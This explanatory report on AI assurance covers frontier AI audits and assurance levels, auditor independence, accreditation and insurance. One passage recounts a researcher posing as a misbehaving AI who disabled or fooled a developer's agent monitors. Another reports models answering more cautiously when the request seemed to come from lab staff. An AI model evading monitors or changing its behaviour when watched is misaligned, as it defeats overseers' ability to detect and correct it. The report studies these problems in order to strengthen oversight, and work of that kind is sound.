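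Assurance also needs continuing access to live systems. Partnership on AI wants policymakers to improve this access. According to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), AI companies have limited incentives to publish what they learn from usage data. Civil society groups therefore do much of the monitoring, with few resources and little inside information.

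One-off tests are poorly suited to AI. In fathomai's newsletter article *The Missing Layer*, Dr Nadkarni of the New York hospital group Mount Sinai explains that traditional assurance works for products that always give the same output for the same input. Many AI systems don't behave this way, and Nadkarni thinks AI agents will need "a completely new set of continuous controls".

An assurance firm could cheaply catch the bank chatbot's false promises by asking it the same questions about missed payments every day and alerting the bank when the answers changed. The firm would not need to see any customer conversations. But to find mistakes nobody had thought to test for, someone would have to read complaints and a sample of real conversations, which companies are most reluctant to share.

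## How would independent auditors examine the leading AI developers?

Under a January 2026 proposal, private auditors would use non-public information to examine frontier developers' safety and security. Each audit report would state one of four levels of confidence. Outside assessors now have much deeper access to some developers than when the proposal appeared, but they still need the companies' consent, and a company can remove evidence from a report before publication.

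Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors set out the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched the non-profit institute AVERI alongside the paper, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The institute plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the auditor itself, as Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also benefit if companies had to buy more of it.

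### What an audit would cover

In a frontier AI audit, auditors would verify a company's claims about its safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers developers of general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best systems. It mainly concerns models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are kept private.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four categories of risk:

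- Intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files.
- Information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The only incidents outside the list involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is a fairly weak test, because the database cannot contain disasters that have not happened yet. They also chose to leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI. The California and New York laws on frontier developers are narrower and leave out all emergent social phenomena.

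### Why auditors would examine the whole company

An auditor can be right about a model and still give a misleading picture of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens. An auditor who tests the public chatbot may overlook a stronger model that only employees use, with fewer safeguards. The company may add a tool or loosen a filter after the test, which changes how the product behaves even though the model is the same. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when an agent links many harmless steps into a harmful task. Finally, a company that protects its public product well may still have poor security around its training systems, so a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

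Auditors would therefore also study a company's computing hardware and governance. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews can show whether the people responsible for safety can actually delay a release, and whether staff cut corners near deadlines.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty".

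| Level | Typical length | Access | Taken on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs and computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
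| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Every model in full, training data, and any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

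Suppose a company claims that its safety policy covers its most capable internal model, which it identifies as Model X. To check this, an auditor has to find out whether Model X is the most capable, whether the policy applies to it, and whether staff follow the policy.

At AAL-1, the company would supply the policy, an organisation chart and a written statement that Model X is its best model. The auditor could test Model X for dangerous abilities, with the safety filters on and off, and ask key staff who is responsible for it. After a few weeks, the auditor could report that the policy applies to Model X on paper and that it found no obvious evidence contradicting the company's claims. The auditor would probably not discover a stronger model if the company chose not to disclose it.

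An AAL-2 auditor would spend months gathering direct evidence, such as records of decisions about Model X, and would rerun some of the company's tests. Suppose the policy requires a security review before employees use a new model, and the records show that employees started using Model X two weeks before the review. An AAL-1 auditor could easily miss this, because the written policy is fine. The AAL-2 auditor could determine whether the company followed its policy in the cases examined, but might still miss a stronger model that appears only in records outside the sample.

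AAL-3 makes hiding a model much harder, because the auditor tries to account for all significant computing. Suppose the company's chips could do 100 units of work in a quarter, and the auditor can explain 95. If training a rival to Model X takes 30 units, the unexplained five are too few to train one. But the same gap six quarters in a row would add up to 30, and five units might be enough to retrain Model X to ignore its safeguards. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company's claim is very likely true, provided the computing records are genuine.

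At AAL-4, the auditor would test the records too. Several teams would work independently, check the chips for tampering, inspect data centres without warning and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. This would let them confirm the claim even if the company were determined to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this much certainty to rely on an agreement about AI safety.

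Even an AAL-4 audit of this claim would not show that Model X is safe, because the company might be faithfully following a poor policy, as it might under the Illinois law.

### Why start with the lower levels?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI among the first examples. They recommend AAL-2 in the near term for the companies closest to the state of the art, whose models will create the greatest dangers first. One way to identify them would be to include any company that had a system within three months of the best during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, if the field invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

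The paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. A small act, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences and leave little trace. The records that would prove a company's honesty also contain many trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they need too much computing to be practical for large models. Developers and assessors have tried secure enclaves only on small models that were not in commercial use. The paper gave possible dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, assuming that large investments would begin soon.

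### How conclusions expire

Any audit conclusion can go out of date, some within days. If the company in the example trains a stronger Model Y, the auditor's finding that Model X is its most capable model will no longer be true.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded automatically until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, and return after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor whatever changes fastest. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks models for changes in their "fingerprints", the patterns in how they respond.

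A tool like this could have warned the bank in the earlier example that its chatbot's underlying model had changed, but not that the new version would make false promises. Developers change their products so often that a sensitive tool would send alerts constantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be before an auditor has to look again.

### What outside assessors do now

At the start of 2026, most outside assessors used the same interface as ordinary customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often took only days. Companies limited how many questions assessors could ask, and sometimes updated a model in the middle of a test. Many companies would not promise to keep the test questions out of their training data, which could make the test worthless if reused. Contracts were confidential, and Google DeepMind often mentioned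 outside testers without naming them. The British and American government institutes had deeper access in some pilots.

METR then ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might pursue goals their developers did not intend. During a four-week assessment, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. This is close to the access needed to check the claim about Model X, although the assessors still had to rely on each company to tell them which model was its most capable.

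One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher acted as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, and would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, which is reassuring only as long as models have to plan in text that the monitors can read.

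Anthropic went further in the autumn, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). US banking and nuclear regulators already place inspectors inside companies, and Brundage and his co-authors had suggested this arrangement as a simple route towards AAL-3.

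Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two reports on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR was evidently free to disagree with the company in public, but it published its disagreement sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is a long time in AI development.

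The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can hold back. METR said it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, much of which METR acknowledges could be interpreted in several ways.

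This work involved more access than AAL-1, but it focused on one subject, so it was not an AAL-2 audit of the whole company.

The White House accord should lead to more assessments. But as Stan points out, the six companies' auditors have no set date for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

### Objections and replies

Brundage and colleagues respond to companies' fear of leaks by pointing out that businesses already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers. An auditor can work on the company's premises, use a monitored laptop and see only part of the information. These precautions reduce the risk of theft but do not determine what the auditor may publish.

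Auditors who work on the premises could grow too close to the company, as government evaluators could. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo warns that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

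Aviation offers some support for this fear. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the US regulator. In internal surveys, 39 per cent reported "undue pressure" from managers. METR's staff at least don't work for the developers they examine, and their November reports suggest that they had not been captured after a few weeks, though a few years would be a better test.

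Chiodo also objects to Anthropic's right to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The November assessment shows that this rule protects conclusions better than it protects the evidence for them.

The tests are immature. If an auditor fails to make a model do something dangerous, someone else may still succeed. Models may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the request seemed to come from an employee of an AI lab. Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples do not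 reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors can partly avoid the problem by attacking the safeguards directly, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, because that test does not depend on how the model behaves.

There are also too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that probably a few hundred people work full-time on such assessments. METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the start of the year, so six people at one company are a large part of METR's workforce. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and his co-authors believe that universities and large professional firms could supply enough people for the lower levels.

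Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators not depend on it financially, and Accenture earns money by helping organisations adopt AI. Outsiders would need to see the terms of the deal to judge how independent Accenture is. Anthropic accepts that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

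Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which would barely notice spending $1 million on an AAL-2 audit. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so the fine alone gives them little reason to buy a thorough audit.

The most serious danger is false comfort. A company could advertise an AAL-1 report as proof of safety, although such limited work would not count as an audit in some other industries. Brundage and his co-authors would require every report to state its level and limits. Financial auditors have done something similar for decades, and much of the public still believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. A clear label will help insurers and government departments that know what AAL-1 means, but most people will hear only that the company passed.

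## Who checks the assurance providers?

Nobody checks the providers of most AI assurance. In Britain, UKAS has begun to check the firms that certify how companies manage AI, but anyone can sell tests of a chatbot without a licence, an exam or an inspection. Buyers seldom know enough to judge the work themselves. Suppose a bank hires two firms to test its chatbot. One asks it fifty easy questions, the other spends a month trying to make it fail, and both report that it works well. If the bank can't tell which test was better, it will probably hire the cheaper firm next time, and the careful firm will have to test less thoroughly or lose the work.

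### When the audited company pays

Under the New York and Illinois laws, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Voluntary assessments of frontier developers are funded partly by philanthropy and partly by the developers themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, audits can become rubber stamps, even if no auditor is consciously biased.

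As a rule of thumb, accountants treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides about 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for an auditor that works only for them to stay below that threshold. With five clients of equal size, the auditor would get 20 per cent of its income from each, and it would need seven to get below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other work. But advising the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

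Someone else could choose the auditor, pay for the audit, or do both.

| Arrangement | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays, but a regulator assigns the auditor | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | With so few specialists, the regulator may have little real choice |
| A regulator pays from a central pool | The auditor does not depend on the company for its next job | The regulator needs staff who can judge auditors, and political pressure may replace commercial pressure |
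| All developers pay a levy | Even a small levy could fund many more audits | If an industry body spends the money, the audited companies may still control it |
| Insurers pay | An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money | Insurers have little reason to investigate harms that their policies exclude |
| Business customers pay | They want to know whether the product works | Each can wait for another to pay, and none of them buys the models that a developer uses only internally |

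*Frontier AI Auditing* covers the last four and combinations of them. It considers payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but recommends no single model because there is little evidence on which works.

One exception it cites is an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors hired by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors were more truthful, and the factories they audited later cut their pollution.

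The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users. Still, the experiment is the strongest reason to think that AI audits would improve if companies stopped choosing their auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. The money that Anthropic and Accenture have since promised for evaluation still comes partly from a company the evaluators will examine.

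### What stands behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

In certification, ISO and IEC publish a standard, a certifier audits companies against it, and an accreditation body assesses the certifier. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. If the bank wanted a certificate, it could hire the certifier BSI to audit its management system, and the accreditation body UKAS would already have assessed whether BSI was fit to do so.

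Certifiers must meet two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from selling advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk to the companies it certifies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to assess certifiers. This prevents a certifier from designing a client's procedures and then approving them, though the client still pays for the certificate.

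UKAS's assessors also watch certifiers at work. In September 2025 UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and another 12 were applying. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited, and that the Dutch accreditation body had approved it too. LRQA has since gained UKAS accreditation, and so has ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026). A certifier can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, so a careful buyer should look up the certifier in CertCheck, UKAS's online directory.

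BSI also takes part in the first step of the chain, as it is Britain's national standards body and helps write international standards. Its subsidiary, BSI Assurance UK, earns money by certifying companies against those standards. Accreditation lets an outsider examine the certifying business, but not decide whether the standard demands enough.

Each check in the chain also covers less than it may seem to. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI states that the certifier has "systems and processes in place" to provide the necessary competence, but UKAS does not repeat BSI's audit of the bank. BSI audits how the bank manages AI, not what the chatbot tells customers. The bank could follow a written procedure for retesting the chatbot after every update, and keep its certificate, without ever including a question about missed payments in the test.

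Some auditors doubt that the certificate shows much even about management. One told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a company could meet some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria with very little work or an enormous amount. Others found the standard so general that two auditors in the same industry might interpret it differently. For example, an auditor may confirm that a company carries out impact assessments without judging whether they are any good.

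### Check the people, the methods or the firms?

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance in its 2025 roadmap.

A scheme could certify assurance methods. For example, a firm might earn a quality mark for its bias audits, so buyers would know what they were getting. But certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have stayed out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and experts still disagree about which methods are best. Buyers could take a quality mark as a sign of a consensus that does not exist, and firms could be reluctant to change a method once they had paid to certify it.

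UKAS could instead accredit whole firms, as it does medical laboratories. The government thought this promising but premature. Assurance firms do such varied work that it would be hard to write requirements to fit them all, and few suitable standards exist.

The government chose to start with the people who provide assurance. Professional certification gives people a qualification for learning a subject, while registration involves an authority assessing the skills and experience they already have. Either would let firms show clients that their staff are competent and give newcomers a recognised way into the work. Assurance firms, particularly small ones, had complained that they could not find suitable staff. The government suggested beginning with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance, but decided that it was too early to create a regulator for the profession.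 It convened a consortium, which is first preparing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

Accreditation has since moved faster than the government's plan implied. When the roadmap came out, no UKAS-accredited body offered a qualification in AI assurance. PECB (2026) says that on 18 August it became the first body UKAS has accredited to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. The accreditation is useful to a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, but it doesn't show that the auditor can find a chatbot's weaknesses.

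A more basic weakness of starting with people is that a qualified auditor may still go easy on a client. The roadmap's approach therefore does more for competence than for independence, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that independence matters a great deal.

### What practitioners think of qualifications

People who do assurance work disagree about how much a qualification would prove. For *Going pro?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included auditors, model testers, technical standards specialists and training providers.

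The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but they disagreed about how to apply it and what to call the work. Some with experience in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined examination, while others found the term useful with clients. It will be hard to set a professional exam until practitioners agree on what the job is.

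They also doubted that one person could be expert in all three areas, and preferred teams of specialists. This complicates any scheme that certifies individuals, because a firm could employ several certified lawyers but nobody who can test a model. The skills also change quickly. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

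Nearly all of them still saw some benefit in certification or accreditation. But a buyer who can't judge an auditor may not be able to judge the auditor's certificate either. Experienced auditors with plenty of clients have little reason to take a course, so a certificate could even suggest that its holder is a beginner. A general qualification might also give someone the confidence to approve a medical or financial system they don't understand.

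The interviewees also disagreed about who should award the qualifications, and many proposed their own organisations. BABL AI, whose chief executive was interviewed, audited Harver's hiring platform and also trains and certifies auditors. Such firms may well know the work best, but they would be setting the entry requirements for their own competitors.

The interviewees expected assurance to become a profession mainly through regulation and customer demand, though most were wary of relying on regulation while governments were loosening their rules. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, announced early enough for firms to train staff. Another complained that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that they had left the market almost entirely to the four largest accountancy firms. Stricter requirements could therefore leave buyers with fewer auditors to choose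 from.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner recommend modular qualifications, with separate tracks for subjects such as technical testing, risk management and law. They also want standards for particular industries alongside general ones. These changes would address the problem of breadth, but not the question of who pays the auditor. The study had only 15 interviewees, several of whom sell audits or training, so it is better evidence of where the field disagrees than of which scheme would work.

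### What professional bodies can add

Professional bodies can hold authority over members after they qualify, which training companies usually can't. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, has called for a register of AI assurance professionals. It says the role of professional bodies is to set standards of competence and ethics, award qualifications and keep members' knowledge up to date. BCS would gain members and fees from a new profession.

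Accountants already have rules they could extend to AI. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), its head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, points to the institute's code of ethics and to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of historical accounts. She thinks ISAE 3000 can apply to AI but leaves open whether it is sufficient. The standard covers how to plan an engagement, gather evidence and report a conclusion, but it doesn't specify how many attacks on a chatbot are enough to test it.

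The UK government treats the UK Cyber Security Council as a precedent. The council was set up partly because cyber security had no universal professional standards. It wrote a common standard of competence and commitment and defined specialisms within the field, so that employers can recognise the kind of expert they need. AI assurance could copy this structure quite easily. The precedent shows that a young field can organise itself, but the roadmap contains no evidence that the council has made computers more secure.

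Professional bodies need a way to deal with members who do bad work. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers, complaints procedures, protection for whistleblowers and published disciplinary decisions, with removal from the register as a possible penalty. It also suggests that membership agreements give the professional body access to information about an auditor's clients. This access may be the hardest part to arrange, because AI companies already worry about what their auditors see. Without it, an investigator might have only the auditor's account of what went wrong.

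### Auditing the auditors

American accountants already had licences and professional bodies when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Andersen could therefore audit work it had helped to design, and it risked losing $52 million in fees if it upset Enron.

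Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, though those companies still pay for their audits. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under government supervision. The PCAOB sets standards for audits of companies listed on American stock exchanges, inspects the firms that carry them out and can punish those that break the rules.

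The board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who paid too little attention to detail or ticked boxes at the risk of missing larger problems. Audits might have been worse without the board, so these findings don't prove that it has failed. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux tested this among foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that blocked them. Auditors who were open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported weaknesses in its financial controls. These are signs of tougher auditing, although they do not show that inspections would have exposed a fraud like Enron's.

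Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government department and compete with AI companies for staff. It would write auditing standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. It could fine them, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement. Several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing, to prevent any one government or industry from controlling the body.

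The body could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the two reached different conclusions, either one of them had made a mistake or the criteria were too vague. The PCAOB can inspect only a sample of the audits it oversees, but with about five frontier developers, an AI body could recheck every audit. For AAL-2 audits, that would cost at least $5 million a year. Finding the people would be harder than finding the money, because the second auditors would have to come from the same small pool as the first and might be reviewing former colleagues.

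Creating such a body would take legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues propose public reports, at least quarterly, on the number and quality of audits. They suggest that philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies pay for these reports, so developers would help fund the assessment of their own auditors.

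## How could insurance reward safer AI?

Insurers can reward safer AI by charging less to cover it, provided they can tell which systems are safer. They did this with steam boilers and electrical goods, but struggled for two decades to do it with cyberattacks. AI has more in common with cyberattacks than with boilers. Insurers also need much the same tests and standards that AI assurance still lacks.

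### What an insurer can do

A company that sells an AI tool may want insurance in case the tool harms a customer who then sues. According to techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance*, the insurer bases the price on the kind of system, the decisions it makes, the harm it could do and the safeguards around it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to test systems as well, because test scores can partly make up for AI's lack of claims history. Their lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks.

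The insurer can also attach conditions. It might cover an AI agent only if a person approves every payment above £1,000. During the year it can inspect the system and ask for repairs before renewing the policy. It also learns from claims which faults cause losses across many companies. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled data on malpractice claims and turned them into advice that, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, contributed to a sharp fall in deaths.

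Finally, the insurer can refuse cover. A refusal hurts a company most when its customers won't buy without proof of insurance, but it rewards safety only if safer companies can still get a policy. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" because they are excluding AI risks without setting standards that a company could meet.

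A company that courts would never hold responsible has little reason to buy liability insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore warn that insurance probably won't work as an incentive without liability.

### When an audit pays for itself

In an invented example, a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a £5 million claim, so its expected annual loss is 0.02 × £5 million = £100,000. The insurer adds a "loading" of 30 per cent for its costs, profit and uncertainty, and charges £130,000. Buyers accept the loading partly because they prefer a known bill to a small chance of ruin. *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation* (Abraham, 2015) examines this preference.

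The company then improves its controls, and an audit convinces the insurer that the chance of a claim has fallen to 1.2 per cent.

| Cover | Yearly chance of a claim | Insurer's expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full £5 million, no audit | 2% | £100,000 | £130,000 |
| Full £5 million, audited controls | 1.2% | £60,000 | £78,000 |
| First £1 million only, no audit | 2% | £20,000 | £26,000 |
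| First £1 million only, audited controls | 1.2% | £12,000 | £15,600 |

With full cover, the premium falls by £52,000. If the audit costs £40,000 a year, the company saves £12,000, although the controls may cost more than that.

If the insurer pays only the first £1 million, the premium falls by just £10,400, far less than the audit costs. The company would have to pay the other £4 million itself, and better controls reduce that expected loss by £32,000 (0.8 per cent of £4 million). The total saving of £42,400 is slightly more than the audit costs, but only if the company could pay the £4 million. A start-up with £2 million would go bankrupt first, so its own expected loss falls by only £16,000. Its total saving is £26,400, which is less than the audit costs. A low limit on cover therefore gives the weakest incentive to the companies least able to pay for the damage they do.

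### Careless clients and careful ones

Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer charged £130,000 regardless of a client's controls, a fully covered company would save nothing on its premium by improving them. Insurers respond by leaving clients to pay part of each loss and by monitoring them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an American study of drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became another 30 per cent safer.

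Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier clients to buy more insurance when the insurer can't tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose half the companies in a market have a 1.2 per cent chance of a £5 million claim and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. An insurer that knows only the average risk would charge everyone £104,000. The careful companies would pay £26,000 too much, and some would go without insurance. If they all left, the insurer would expect to pay out £100,000 on each remaining policy and have only £4,000 left for its costs, so it would have to raise the price.

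A credible audit prevents this by letting careful companies prove they are careful. Compulsory insurance also prevents it by keeping everyone in the market, as Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), but it doesn't by itself earn the careful companies a discount.

### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurers depend on covering many risks that rarely lead to claims at the same time. With 1,000 policies, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a claim in a year, an insurer should expect 20 claims a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly number of claims typically is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so most years would bring between 15 and 25 claims.

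Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and a single fault triggers every claim. The average is still 20 claims a year, but there are none in 98 per cent of years and 1,000 in the other 2 per cent. The standard deviation rises to 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140. At £5 million a claim, a bad year costs £5 billion. Premiums of £130,000 per company bring in £130 million a year, so it would take more than 38 years of premiums to pay for one bad year.

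Real AI risks fall between these extremes, because a fault that ruins one product may not affect another. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, who advise insurers to exclude shared losses that are currently uninsurable, such as those from a failure at a model's provider. The bank whose agent began making false promises after a model update might then have no cover for that fault. Auditing the bank wouldn't solve the insurer's problem, because the insurer's other clients use the same model, so it also needs someone to examine the model's developer.

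### Boilers, electricity and cyberattacks

Steam boilers were well suited to insurance because an inspector could see a corroded plate, the owner could replace it, and an explosion in one factory did not set off explosions in others. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, combined insurance with safety work, and its specifications became the usual guide to designing and maintaining boilers.

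Fire insurers could hardly examine every lamp and switch in a building, so in 1894 they backed a laboratory, later called Underwriters Laboratories (UL), to test electrical products. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, just as AI developers pay their auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that UL has stayed rigorous because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a safety mark they can rely on. But a rogue AI model might attack a company that never bought anything from its developer, so the developer's customers have much less reason to insist on strict tests for that danger.

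Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance and the least encouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers began with little data because companies kept most attacks secret. They assessed clients with long questionnaires but based most premiums on revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. In 2019 and 2020 they failed to foresee a surge in ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment), and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept findings from being recorded in case someone used them in court.

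Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on some controls that every client must have, such as two-step login. According to *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an opinion article from Insurance Thought Leadership, the ransomware attacks forced insurers to check what applicants told them, which had often been wrong.

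Trout also notes that an AI system is much cheaper to stress-test than a nuclear power plant. But according to Insurance Thought Leadership, probing a public chatbot doesn't show what an AI agent has permission to do or who must approve its decisions. An insurer needs access to the company to find that out, but a rival that asks fewer questions may win the client.

### Do insurers regulate, or only limit the damage?

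The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers could sometimes do a regulator's job better than the government, because they are good at collecting and using information about risk. Anat Lior considered insurance as a way to regulate AI in *Insuring AI* (2021).

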